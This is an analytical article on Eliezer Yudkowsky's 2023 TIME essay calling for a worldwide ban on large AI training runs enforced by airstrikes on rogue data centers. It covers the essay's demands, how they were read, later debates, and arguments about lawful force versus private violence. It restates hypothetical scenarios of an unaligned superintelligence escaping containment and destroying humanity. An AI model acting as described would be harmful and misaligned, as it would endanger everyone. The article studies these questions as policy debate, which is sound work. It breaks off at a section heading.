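# The 2023 call to enforce AI limits by airstrikes on data centers

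## The essay, its author and its occasion

*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher on the dangers of artificial intelligence, appeared in TIME magazine on March 29, 2023. It called for a worldwide, indefinite ban on training the most powerful AI systems. States would agree to the ban and be willing to bomb any data center that violated it. Critics took this as a call for violence, while Yudkowsky and his defenders answered that he had proposed a law, and that law always rests on force. The dispute resumed in April 2026, after attacks on the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI.

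A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans at every kind of thinking that matters for acting in the world. Developers produce an AI model in a training run, a long computation on many chips that adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers improve. Most of the chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), originally designed for drawing images. They suit AI because they do many small calculations in parallel. A GPU cluster is a large group of these chips working together, usually in one data center. A moratorium is a halt to some activity, usually temporary, though the one Yudkowsky proposes has no end date.

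### Yudkowsky and MIRI

Yudkowsky is a decision theorist, meaning he studies how an ideally rational agent would choose. TIME later described him as one of the founders of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their creators want, and noted that he attended neither high school nor college. According to his TIME author page, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he has worked on the problem since 2001. His estimate of the danger is extreme even among people who worry about it. In *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times reporter recalled that at their first meeting, Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would kill the reporter at 99.5 percent.

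He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He then decided that the assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It spent most of the next two decades looking for a technical solution, at first through mathematical theory and community-building, and from 2017 through a program that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that this program had "largely failed," meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

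He did not yet look to governments for one. When readers put their hopes in regulation, he told them to try first for a ban on gain-of-function research (experiments that can make viruses more dangerous). He thought this was a much easier case, and that trying it would either teach them something or end their optimism. MIRI likewise thought an international agreement would be so obviously difficult that, until 2023, it placed more hope in a technical fix.

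MIRI gave two reasons for changing that judgment. It had become even less hopeful that a technical solution would come in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's language models of 2022 and 2023, were more capable than some of its staff had expected. The public and policymakers also took the idea of extinction by AI more seriously than MIRI had expected. The TIME essay was part of the evidence for this, since it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. By its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI was calling public communication and policy change its new top priority. Its stated objective in its May 2024 communications strategy was to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide.

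MIRI's leadership wrote in the January update that policy work seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan they knew of seemed even less likely to. As a fallback, they proposed an "off switch," meaning the legal and technical means to halt AI development later if governments wanted to. Yudkowsky later told a reader who had traced the institute's change of course that he was no great optimist about policy, but "There is just nothing else left." Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with the new priorities in a footnote to the update. She thought that research was what the institute did best, and that well-grounded technical arguments aimed at regulators and laboratories would achieve more in the next one to three years than hoping for substantial regulation.

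The essay came from someone who had spent twenty years working on the alternative to a ban and who turned to a ban with little faith that anyone would adopt it. He said so on March 31, 2023, in one of two addenda he posted on Twitter. A forum copy of the TIME text reproduces both. This background explains why he made so little effort to trim the proposal to what governments might accept, though it doesn't make the proposal any better or worse as policy.

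### The pause letter

Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The letter is dated March 22, 2023, on the institute's page, but it became news on March 29, and Yudkowsky's essay of that day refers to it as published "today." Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at that point, including Elon Musk, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The total on the institute's page later passed 31,000.

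*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, checked by independent auditors, to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt." The letter also called for new regulators, liability for harm done by AI, public money for safety research, and the tracking of large pools of computing power.

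The open letter's request was narrower than some headlines suggested. *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which the Future of Life Institute published two days after Yudkowsky's essay, states that the institute was not seeking a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market.

Yudkowsky wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected those who had signed the letter. He had refused to sign because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. Still, both texts propose a government moratorium and the tracking of computing power. They differ on how long the halt should last and on what to do about a country that ignores it, which the letter does not address.

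### The argument

The letter's signatories wrote about AI that had become "human-competitive." Yudkowsky believed the danger begins when AI becomes smarter than humans. He thought a laboratory might cross the critical line without noticing, because nobody can calculate in advance where it lies.

A modern AI model consists of enormous arrays of numbers adjusted during training, and its developers cannot tell from those numbers what it is aiming at. Yudkowsky granted that one could in principle build an AI that cares about human beings, but he held that nobody knows how. Without that care, he argued, the AI would have no reason to hate people or to spare them, and it would have uses for the matter they are made of.

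Yudkowsky argued that humanity could not expect to win a conflict with such an AI, comparing it to a ten-year-old playing chess against a top chess program, or the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first. He also argued that keeping the AI inside a computer would not contain it for long, because anyone can already email a DNA sequence to a laboratory that will make the corresponding protein, and an AI could use the same service to start acting in the physical world. His argument does not require the AI to be conscious.

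Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was far too short to make superintelligence safe. Engineers normally learn from failures such as a collapsed bridge, but he argued that if the first superintelligence is unsafe, everyone will die and nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. Its builders would therefore have to succeed at the first serious attempt, and he saw no preparation that matched the task. He wrote that OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the alignment work and that its rival DeepMind had no plan at all. AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its 2023 abilities, and he thought making a superintelligence safe could easily take half as long.

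Yudkowsky reported that many researchers privately expected a catastrophe but kept working because others would carry on if they resigned. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each participant does what seems sensible alone but the group gets a result that none of them wanted. A halt in one company or one country would not solve the problem, so he appealed to the rest of humanity to impose a halt on everyone.

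Some parts of this argument are more secure than others. Many people who reject the conclusion accept that developers understand their models poorly, and the collective action problem is familiar from arms control and fisheries. The contested step is from "nobody knows how to make it safe" to the near-certainty that it will kill everyone. Yudkowsky asserts this step in the essay, illustrates it with comparisons, and leaves the detailed case to his other writings. His pessimism about the time needed is also open to challenge. One reader of MIRI's 2024 update objected that perhaps ten or twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and that this was too small a sample to judge whether the problem might be solved within ten years. The essay's demands depend heavily on these two steps. Someone who puts the risk at a few percent, or who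 expects the research to succeed soon, can favor a pause and auditors and still find the rest of the program grossly disproportionate.

### The demands

Yudkowsky then listed what he thought survival required. In the order of the TIME text, and leaving out the rhetoric, states should:

1. Shut down all the large GPU clusters and all the large training runs.
2. Set a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and lower it over the years, because better algorithms will get more out of the same chips.
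3. Make no exceptions for governments and militaries.
4. Conclude multinational agreements immediately, so that the forbidden work does not move to another country.
5. Track every GPU sold.
6. Be ready to use military force if intelligence shows that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster.
7. Declare openly in their diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

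Yudkowsky considered one exemption, for AI trained only on biology and biotechnology problems, without internet text and not to the point where it could talk or plan. He would drop even that if it complicated matters. He added that if the United States acted first, it would have to show China that it was not seeking an advantage.

The proposal targets hardware, which is easier for a government to control than ideas. A large training run needs thousands of chips, along with power and cooling, and a state can count chips and look for the buildings that house them. Enforcement gets harder as the ceiling on computing power falls, because smaller clusters are easier to hide. Yudkowsky did not say what the ceiling should be, which body would decide whether a site had broken the rule, what standard of evidence the intelligence reports would have to meet, or what sequence of warnings or sanctions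 would come before an attack. MIRI later wrote a draft treaty to fill such gaps.

The controversy grew out of the last two demands. In one passage, Yudkowsky told states to fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." A rogue data center here is a large computing site built or run in defiance of the ban, and in his example it is in a country that has not joined the treaty. In the other passage, he wanted it made clear that "allied nuclear countries are willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" if that was what it took to reduce the risk from large training runs.

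Both passages are the same in the TIME text, in a reprint of April 17, 2023, and in the long extracts that readers posted to discussion forums while the letter was still news. The copies differ on the third demand. The TIME text and the reprint have "No exceptions for governments and militaries," while the forum extracts have "No exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries." Two posters are unlikely to have added the same words independently, though one may have copied the other. Most likely, the longer sentence came first and someone shortened it within about three weeks of publication, but no dated correction confirms this. The difference hardly affects the meaning, because the surrounding sentences rule out exemptions in either version. The headline also varies, and TIME's author page lists the essay as *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough*.

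Understanding the reactions to these passages requires distinguishing lawful force from private violence. Lawful force is coercion by a public authority under rules announced beforehand, whether or not it is just. Private violence is an attack on people or property by individuals or groups without public authority. A police officer who arrests a burglar uses lawful force, while someone who sets fire to a laboratory commits private violence, whatever their reasons. In the essay, Yudkowsky addressed his demands to states and did not ask individuals to attack anyone. It is much less clear whether an airstrike on a country that never joined the treaty would be lawful.

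## What the airstrike sentence proposes, and how it was read

Most of the dispute over the essay concerns two sentences totaling fewer than ninety words. Accounts of them differ on who would act, against whom, with what weapon, on what condition, and after what warning.

### What the two sentences specify

Both sentences in the TIME text are commands that don't name who should act. Yudkowsky had just called for multinational agreements and went on to write of "allied nuclear countries," so the actor is a state or a group of allied states. He didn't say who would decide on a strike, so his wording is equally consistent with a vote by all the members and a single air force acting on its own intelligence.

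The target would be in "a country outside the agreement," meaning one that has not joined the treaty. The condition is an intelligence report that this country "is building a GPU cluster." Yudkowsky wrote of "large" clusters earlier in the paragraph but did not repeat the word here, so only the context excludes small or harmless sites. The condition could be met during construction, before anyone had trained anything there. Because no agreement existed in March 2023, no data center met the condition when he published. He was proposing a conditional threat to use force only if someone crossed a stated line.

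He named an airstrike as the means but did not say the weapon would be conventional. He wanted states to announce in their diplomacy how seriously they took the danger, but he did not describe an ultimatum to the country that would be struck.

Yudkowsky filled some of these gaps three years later in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), a post written after the attacks on Altman's home. He imagined that North Korea, which he credited with around fifty nuclear bombs, had stolen chips and built an unmonitored data center. Diplomats would first tell the North Koreans that they were terrifying the United States and China, and that the site would be destroyed with conventional weapons unless they shut it down. Yudkowsky doubted that North Korea would respond to a strike with nuclear weapons, since that would end badly for it, but he thought the allies should accept the risk. Readers in 2023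 did not have this rule, which is much fuller than the one in the essay.

### Treaty enforcement or preventive attack

Defenders of the essay usually described the airstrike as the means of enforcing a treaty, and the words "agreement," "moratorium" and "violated" support that reading. But the proposal also covers countries "outside the agreement." A treaty ordinarily binds only the states that join it, so an attack on a state that never joined is hard to call enforcement.

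Readers argued over this in an Effective Altruism Forum thread that carries the essay's full title, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*. One participant had defended international treaties "with teeth." A critic replied that Yudkowsky wanted to attack any country building AI above a certain level, whether or not it had signed, and that "with teeth" hid the fact that this meant war. A defender compared the case to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that a country that stayed out of that treaty and then flagrantly built biological weapons could also expect retaliation, perhaps military. The defender assumed that diplomacy and then sanctions would come before any attack, and that smaller countries might give in once the major powers had agreed.

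Another participant took a "rogue data center" to mean a site run by a private group or a terrorist cell, which the local government would presumably help close. The objection was that, unless the group worked from a ship in international waters, its data center would stand on some state's territory, and bombing it would violate that state's sovereignty.

Yudkowsky largely settled the question in his addendum of March 31, 2023, which shows that he chose the phrase "outside the agreement" deliberately. He agreed with critics that most treaties bind only their signatories, and he called a declared intention to strike an outsider "extraordinary." As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. He wanted the power to strike outsiders because he thought a plan that needed every country to join voluntarily would be impossible, whereas allied countries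 willing to act against non-signatories might survive even if Russia refused to take part. Whether such an attack could be lawful is a separate question.

He wrote in the same addendum that the allies should be willing to destroy the site "preemptively," a word that makes the proposal sound more justified than it is. A preemptive strike responds to an attack that is about to happen, while a preventive strike responds to a danger that may come later, such as a half-built cluster. The text is best read as proposing that states threaten preventive strikes against countries outside the treaty. An early critic on the EA Forum came close to this reading, writing that a very prominent member of the community wanted governments to commit in advance to strikes, even against nuclear powers. The critic edited the comment after another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky was not asking for any particular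 strike now.

This reading does not settle how many countries must join before the threat looks like law. One participant, who was fairly comfortable with the proposal, wished critics would focus on this question. If only the NATO countries agreed and then threatened China, the participant asked, how would that differ from the mafia sending threatening letters to AI developers? Adding China to the group and threatening Russia did not obviously solve the problem. It bothered the participant that Yudkowsky had spelled out so little about it.

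### The nuclear reading

Yudkowsky's essay contains no nuclear threat, only a willingness to accept the risk of a nuclear exchange. Some readers nevertheless thought he wanted states to use nuclear weapons, or at least to threaten to. The clearest case in the press is Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, which reported him as saying that the world must "threaten to nuke countries" that would not stop their research. The headline is closer to the essay than the article is. "Preferable" is a harsh but recognizable summary of two views Yudkowsky did hold: that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that building advanced AI would end in extinction.

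Vice also made an objection that doesn't depend on the misreading, which was that an American or Chinese airstrike on the other's territory would start a war. It noted that the Pentagon had recently shot down a Chinese balloon, and argued that nobody should expect a gentler response to the bombing of a data center in San Antonio. In the video script *AI doomers will doom us*, Haldar likewise accused Yudkowsky of being willing to doom humanity for real to avoid a theoretical doom. Haldar's account of the proposal includes the nuclear risk but omits the treaty, so the airstrikes would hit any data center that "could possibly be training an AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses people in all areas).

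Yudkowsky replied on March 31 that he had never suggested being the first side in a conflict to use a nuclear weapon. The strike would be conventional, and the nuclear risk would come from possible retaliation by the country that lost its data center. He wrote that the taboo against first use still made sense to him, and that he would have said so "in words, very clearly" if he had meant to break it.

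He gave the example of Britain, the United States and China believing that a large GPU cluster being built in Russia might kill everyone. They would not let Russia finish it even if they were certain Russia would answer an airstrike with nuclear weapons. They would then have a vital need to tell Russia this well in advance. Otherwise Russia might expect the allies to back down, the allies might attack anyway, and both sides would end up in a war neither had expected. He added that this advice would hold even if the belief about the cluster were false.

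The clarification fits the essay's wording. An airstrike is the only use of force by the allies that the essay mentions, and to "run some risk" of an exchange means accepting that one may happen, not setting out to cause it. But the word "exchange" doesn't specify who fires first, and Yudkowsky did not rule out first use in the essay. He thought nobody would read the essay as proposing first use unless someone had already misled them. The EA Forum thread is evidence against that. One participant, who was defending the proposal and so had no motive to make Yudkowsky look worse, assumed that the military response would "plausibly" include nuclear weapons, perhaps against hardened data centers. The participant withdrew the remark after reading the clarification.

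### The reading as a hint to individuals

In 2026 Yudkowsky complained that some people had read the sentence as a disguised incitement to unlawful violence. This reading has the least support in the text. Private citizens cannot carry out airstrikes, and the surrounding demands, for treaties, diplomacy and the tracking of GPU sales, are matters for governments. Yudkowsky also pointed out in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that a person who destroyed one domestic data center with a truck bomb would leave all the others running.

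The most one can say for this reading is that the slogan "shut it all down" has no subject either, and that it appeared in a mass-market magazine beside the claim that everyone would otherwise die. Futurism made the essay sound more like a general license by adding "by any means necessary," a phrase that is not in the essay, and described it as a call to "militantly put an end" to AI. One EA Forum participant predicted that such extreme claims would lead to terrorist attacks on GPU clusters or on people who work in AI. Someone can make that prediction without believing that Yudkowsky intended such attacks.

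### The reception in 2023

Press coverage varied more than Yudkowsky's later complaints suggest. Business Insider led with his demand to shut everything down and his view that the pause letter did not go far enough. The trade publication DatacenterDynamics used his own sentence as its headline, *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*. Futurism mocked his appeal to the fate of children but ended by granting that a man who had spent his life on the subject might be worth listening to.

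The essay also came up at a White House press briefing. The person who posted a clip of the briefing on the EA Forum compared it to *Don't Look Up*, a satirical film in which officials fail to take an approaching comet seriously. Few essays on AI risk had attracted that kind of attention, and people who disliked the airstrike sentence had to weigh the harm it did against the audience the essay had reached.

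On LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, one commenter in the thread on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* agreed with most of the details and thought that the range of things one could say about AI in public had widened noticeably in the past few weeks. EA Forum readers were more divided. One expected the essay to alienate people. Another sent it to four friends who did not work on AI to see whether it would.

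All four friends thought AI development needed more safeguards or should slow down. Two found the tone overwrought or over the top and complained of missing steps in the argument, such as why an AI would want the atoms that people are made of. The published summary of their reactions does not mention the airstrike. Four friends of one forum member don't represent TIME's readers, and people tend to be polite about what a friend sends them. Still, their reactions suggest that the sentence did not dominate everyone's first impression.

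A blogger who shared most of Yudkowsky's fears, though not his certainty, published a long response. He complained that the loudest critics had skipped the question of whether AI was dangerous and had treated a last resort under an international agreement as a demand for an immediate airstrike. He denied that the essay was a call for violence in any normal sense. Still, he said he would have left out both notorious sentences and kept the request for a worldwide ban, even though this would have made the essay less stark. He did not call Yudkowsky's choice a mistake. The essay's bluntness had done damage, but the essay had also reached the White House, and nobody could tell how much the bluntness had contributed to that success.

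### "Bombing" and "nuking" data centers

By 2026 the phrase "bombing data centers" had become a common shorthand for the essay. In his post that year, Yudkowsky called it a fabricated quotation and those who used it liars. He had written "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike," and he thought he had chosen those words carefully, though TIME had given him only one day to write the piece. He argued that anyone who read them would understand that he meant state force in defense of an existing ban. When people told him that the difference was not important, he replied that "if it is worth it to you to lie about, it must be important."

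He is right that neither "bomb" nor "nuke" appears in the essay, so anyone who attributes either word to it in quotation marks is misquoting him. But most of the coverage was paraphrase, which may use other words as long as it keeps the meaning.

"Bomb data centers" accurately describes the physical act. An airstrike is a bombing that destroys the building and may kill the people who work there, so someone who objects to the proposal on that ground has not misunderstood it. But the phrase omits who would carry out the attack. Anybody can plant a bomb, while only a state or something like one can order an airstrike. The phrase also omits "rogue," which indicates that the data center is violating a ban. And it omits "be willing to," which describes a conditional readiness that may never lead to an attack, whereas "calls for bombing" suggests that the speaker wants the bombing to happen.

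Some paraphrases lose much more than others. AI Magazine's *Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed* summarized the essay as "We may have to bomb rogue data centres to save humanity." This version uses the disputed verb "bomb" and omits the treaty, but it is still reasonably fair because "may have to" and "rogue" preserve the condition and the target. Futurism's headline, preserved in the Lifeboat Foundation's repost, *Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers*, omits the ban, the states and the condition. The article quoted the sentence almost exactly, so its readers could correct the impression, but many people who share a headline don't read that far.

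Using the word "bomb" isn't by itself evidence of bad faith. The blogger who defended Yudkowsky at length in 2023 also wrote of being willing to bomb a data center, and he explained that the threat was meant to deter anyone from building it.

The complaint about "nuking data centers" is stronger, because that paraphrase misstates the proposal. Yudkowsky noted that a conventional missile would be enough, and that he regarded the taboo on first use of nuclear weapons as one of the great achievements of the postwar era.

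His own retelling is not entirely accurate either. In the 2026 post, he claimed to have said that the allies might have to strike "if diplomacy failed," but those words are not in the essay. He also described the target as someone who "tried to defy the ban," which suggests a country that broke the treaty, while the essay's example is a country that never accepted it. Unlike the critics' changes, which make the proposal sound worse, these make it sound more moderate.

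### The Shapira–Alioto debate

A few days after the attacks on Altman's home, Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate program about the dangers of AI, offered to debate anyone who thought that people like him had called for violence. John Alioto, an independent AI engineer who has worked with companies such as Microsoft and Google, accepted. Shapira published the recording and a transcript as *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* (2026).

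Shapira pictured a policy as a tree of possibilities. On most branches of Yudkowsky's tree, the major powers sign the treaty, nobody dares to break it, and nothing is bombed. One branch ends in an airstrike. Shapira said the treaty was the main proposal and the airstrike a caveat, and thought it misleading to name the whole policy after the airstrike.

Alioto agreed that Yudkowsky had not called for lawless violence and bore no blame for what others did, but accused him of "violent rhetoric." He argued that an airstrike is violence and that people work in data centers, so a public appeal for an airstrike is an appeal for violence, even if that violence turns out to be lawful and justified.

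Shapira tested this definition with other cases. He asked whether it would be violent rhetoric to propose that guards shoot intruders who threaten vital infrastructure. Alioto said yes, though he considered the policy justified. He also accepted that a law carrying the death penalty "includes violence", but not that all talk of enforced laws was violent, since the penalty for breaking some laws is a parking ticket. Shapira allowed that the term could be defined this way but thought the definition pathological, because it would cover any proposal for a law that the state is prepared to back with deadly force. By then the two men were disagreeing about a label, since both accepted that the proposal included a possible airstrike and that Yudkowsky had meant one ordered by governments.

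They also disagreed about what the sentence covers, and Alioto read it more closely. Shapira kept citing the case of a violator of a treaty that the world had voted for. Alioto answered that Yudkowsky had made no exception for non-signatories, allies or civilian areas. If France stayed out of the treaty and had a large cluster in the middle of Paris, the sentence would seem to permit an attack on Paris, even if the machines were only streaming video games. Shapira conceded much of this. He said that if only the United States and China signed and then bombed French or Russian data centers, one could fairly call that lawless, and perhaps egregiously violent.

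Alioto also went beyond the text when he said that a single country would decide "unilaterally." Yudkowsky neither specified a vote nor ruled one out.

The most useful part of the debate was about how Yudkowsky should have worded the sentence. Alioto suggested that a broad coalition would be a "strong deterrent," and he accepted Shapira's version, "be willing to exercise sufficient enforcement." He would even have accepted "military intervention." When Shapira asked whether such a phrase would still make him picture an airstrike, Alioto said he would picture a coalition choosing among many options, from a phone call to sanctions to military action. He thought this wording was more responsible because it would cause less alarm and be harder to misinterpret.

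Shapira replied that vague wording could lead to weak treaties. Governments might agree on a fine of a billion dollars a year and think it was enough, but some country might gladly pay it so that it could build a superintelligence. Alioto agreed that such a fine would be useless but thought intelligent readers would understand that "sufficient" ruled it out.

The suggested rewrites do not fix the faults Alioto found. "Sufficient enforcement" makes no exception for France or for civilians and requires no vote. It is also broader than the original, because an airstrike is one kind of force while "sufficient" covers whatever is needed, including nuclear weapons. Alioto read the milder phrase charitably and assumed the missing safeguards. A reader who was as charitable toward "airstrike" would find the original acceptable too. His definition is also inconsistent, since "military intervention"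 involves violence just as "airstrike" does. The rewrites address only his worry that a vivid word in a mass-market magazine may frighten or mislead.

### Naming the force or leaving it unstated

Yudkowsky's first reason for mentioning force explicitly was honesty. In his March 30 addendum, he recalled George Orwell's view that euphemisms help brutal policies win support by hiding the harm they do. He wrote that an effective treaty may mean sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people, and that saying so helps an honest opponent argue that the treaty isn't worth it.

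In 2026 Yudkowsky added more practical reasons. Some treaties exist only on paper, and he wanted to make clear this one could not. If he had left enforcement out, critics would have said he did not realize somebody would have to enforce his "pretty treaty." He also argued that vague threats cause wars. He cited one historical view that Hitler read Britain's 1939 warnings about Poland without his diplomats' help, mistook the polite phrasing for conciliation, and invaded. He thought Saddam Hussein had similarly misread diplomatic language before invading Kuwait in 1990.

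Alioto advised saving such language for private meetings with presidents. He argued that before any treaty exists, talk of airstrikes in TIME deters nobody and alienates the readers Yudkowsky needs to persuade. One reader in 2023 first reacted the same way and wished Yudkowsky had simply written "make it illegal." On reflection this reader was less sure, because politicians who want a new law often talk openly about long prison sentences, and the promise of punishment may make their supporters more enthusiastic.

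The argument from deterrence is weaker for the essay than for a government, because a threat deters when it comes from someone who can carry it out. In March 2023 Yudkowsky had no coalition or military behind him. His examples from 1939 and 1990 give a future alliance good reason to write clear diplomatic notes, but they give a magazine writer much less reason to be as explicit.

The argument from honesty does apply to the essay. People asked to support a worldwide ban ought to know that it might lead to an attack on a country that never agreed to it, and the phrase "sufficient enforcement" would have hidden that from them. But honesty also required stating the limits on that force. Yudkowsky published the most alarming parts of his proposal without saying that the weapons would be conventional and that he rejected first use of nuclear weapons, which he added two days later, or that the target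 would be warned, which he described in 2026. A few more clauses could have included all of this and prevented some of the dispute over what he meant, though not the objection to bombing a country that never signed.

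## Whether lawful force differs in principle from private violence

Yudkowsky's openness about force raises the question of why, if a computing site is dangerous enough for an air force to destroy, a private person who believes the same thing shouldn't burn down a laboratory. He answered that lawful force and private violence differ morally, and argued this briefly in 2023 and more fully in 2026.

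### The argument

In the March 30 addendum to *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, Yudkowsky paired Orwell's warning about euphemism with a view he took from the American science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein. Heinlein thought that citizens who carry no gun should not feel morally superior to the police and soldiers who carry guns on their behalf, and that people who eat meat should be willing to visit a farm and try slaughtering a chicken. Yudkowsky applied this to legislation, arguing that people who defy a law go to jail and guards will shoot them if they try to escape, so anyone who asks for a law is asking for this enforcement too. He also held that threatening force without ever having to use it is "not very morally distinct" from using it, though he thought Orwell would have cared more about how many people actually died.

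Having said this, Yudkowsky could not defend the treaty merely by predicting that nobody would have to enforce it, so he appealed to ordinary speech. Someone who says "I do not endorse the use of violence" usually doesn't mean that nobody may punch a mugger, or that all taxation should end. He gave the example of a city councilor who enforces rules against building new housing. He thinks such rules are wrong and admits that they are backed by force. But he does not endorse shooting the councilor, and he thinks a killer who said "They were being violent!" would be misusing the word. The example shows that most people distinguish lawful force from private violence, but it doesn't explain why they should.

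Yudkowsky's post *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* opens with a remark by the American humorist P. J. O'Rourke that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head. As a boy, Yudkowsky concluded from it that government is violence. He now thinks there are two kinds of violence. In a well-functioning state, force comes from a few licensed sources (the country, state, county and city) whose rules even a fairly dim person can learn. Someone who pays their taxes does not get shot. Force of this kind is meant to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided."

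Put as premises, the argument runs:

1. People can foresee and avoid force that comes from a short list of known sources acting under published rules.
2. This makes a moral difference to the people who live under that force, even when the rules are unjust.
3. A strike that enforces an AI treaty would be force of this kind, and a private attack would not.
4. Therefore, someone who advocates the strike is not committed to approving of the private attack.

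The conclusion requires only one morally relevant difference between the two acts. A person can consistently support prisons and oppose kidnapping, although both involve locking people up. It does not follow that the treaty would be just or that private violence is always wrong, and Yudkowsky claimed neither. In 2023 he allowed that one could make a case for John Brown, the abolitionist who seized a federal arsenal in Virginia in 1859 in the hope of starting an armed revolt against slavery. Brown broke the law, but almost everyone now thinks his cause was right. In 2026 Yudkowsky gave the example of a peasant whose lord plunders him legally, because the law compels the peasant to hand over two thirds of the harvest for very little in return.

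The two versions are compatible, even though the 2023 remark treats threatening force as nearly as bad as using it and the 2026 argument says it counts in a threat's favor that people can avoid the force. The 2023 remark is about whoever makes the threat, who needs reasons good enough to justify carrying it out, while the 2026 argument is about the people threatened, who are much better off with a way to escape. A government can therefore need a full justification for its threat and still treat people better by telling them how to stay safe.

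### The death is the same

A commenter on LessWrong objected in 2023 that authorization does not make an act less violent. A police officer who shoots someone may act legally, and even morally, but the person is dead either way. If legal force didn't count as violence, the commenter wrote, the American bombing of Vietnam would have been nonviolent. The commenter, who is German, did not find legality inherently reassuring and thought that people who confuse it with morality come to tolerate evil.

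This is a good objection to Yudkowsky's use of the word "violence." English speakers say "police violence" and "the violence of war," so ordinary usage supports him only in part. But the objection does not refute the distinction between lawful force and private violence. Another reader replied that Yudkowsky had made a point of acknowledging the violence, and in 2026 he did so again, writing that a bullet makes no smaller hole when it comes from someone in "a tidy uniform." He was claiming that lawful force is different for everyone who has not been shot, because if they know who may use force and on what grounds, they can plan their lives, and most of them will never encounter it.

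The commenter also said they would not bomb a data center even if their own government told them to and the law allowed it. They concluded that they should not ask their government to do it for them, because the act is no better when someone else carries it out. This argument uses Heinlein's rule about the chicken against the proposal, and the commenter applied the same rule to meat. Yudkowsky accepts the rule, so leaving the strike to a pilot would not relieve him of responsibility for it.

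But the rule requires only that he be willing to carry out the same act. He advocates a strike that a coalition has decided on after warning the target, so he ought to be willing to fly the plane under those conditions. That does not commit him to attacking a data center on his own, just as a meat-eater who passes Heinlein's test on a farm has not agreed to kill the neighbor's hens. The commenter also thought that anyone who wanted the treaty to work had to support violent enforcement as a last resort. For that reason, they refused to sign any of the letters and sympathized with Yudkowsky for speaking plainly.

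### Predictable force and state force

Yudkowsky limited his first premise to "a high-functioning ideal state—not all actual countries." Readers of the 2026 post pressed on that limit.

One reader accepted that predictable punishment under known norms is better than vigilantism, but saw no argument for identifying predictable punishment with states and vigilantism with everyone else. The reader cited the English Civil War of the 1640s, in which Parliament fought King Charles I. In the reader's view, Parliament's use of force was legitimate because it kept to norms the Crown was violating, not because Parliament was an organ of the state. The reader added that many states make exceptions to their own rules and then use force capriciously. The 2023 commenter's example of Breonna Taylor illustrates this point. Police shot her in her own home in Kentucky in 2020, and although the officers worked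 for the state, she had no idea who was shooting or why.

A reader in Russia found the distinction between lawful force and private violence unintuitive, and realized only the next day that this came from living there. According to a Russian proverb, the severity of the laws is offset by the fact that nobody has to obey them. The reader wrote that Russia defines fraud so broadly that it covers almost any commerce, and that the authorities used this offense against the opposition politician Alexei Navalny when he began his investigations. The reader also said that calling the war against Ukraine a war is a felony. In a country with the rule of law, the reader wrote, legislators want people to keep the laws, but under a regime like Russia's everybody is supposed to break them, so that officials can punish whomever they choose and call it legal. Until the war, at least, Russians could mostly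 stay safe by not attracting the government's attention, but they could not have learned how to do so from the statutes.

These cases show that the first premise describes good law rather than governments in general, though they do not refute it. Yudkowsky can't assume a strike will be predictable just because a government orders it. The rule also has to be clear, and the governments enforcing it have to follow it.

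Predictability is also not enough to make force lawful, because criminal violence can be predictable too. A gang that collects a fixed monthly fee, and hurts only the shopkeepers who don't pay, uses violence that its victims can foresee and avoid. If a militant group published a limit on computing power and promised to burn down any laboratory that exceeded it, laboratories could learn the rule and comply, but hardly anyone would call the arson lawful.

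Yudkowsky has to reply that the list of possible sources of violence must stay short. If one group may enforce its own limit on AI, another may enforce a stricter one, and a third may attack companies for slowing down. Each campaign might be predictable by itself, but nobody could keep track of them all. He wrote that people dislike "unguessably long lists" of those who might use violence against them. This is a good answer to the militants, but a short list is valuable whoever is on it, so there must be some further reason to include a parliament and exclude the gang.

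### Who gets the chance to comply

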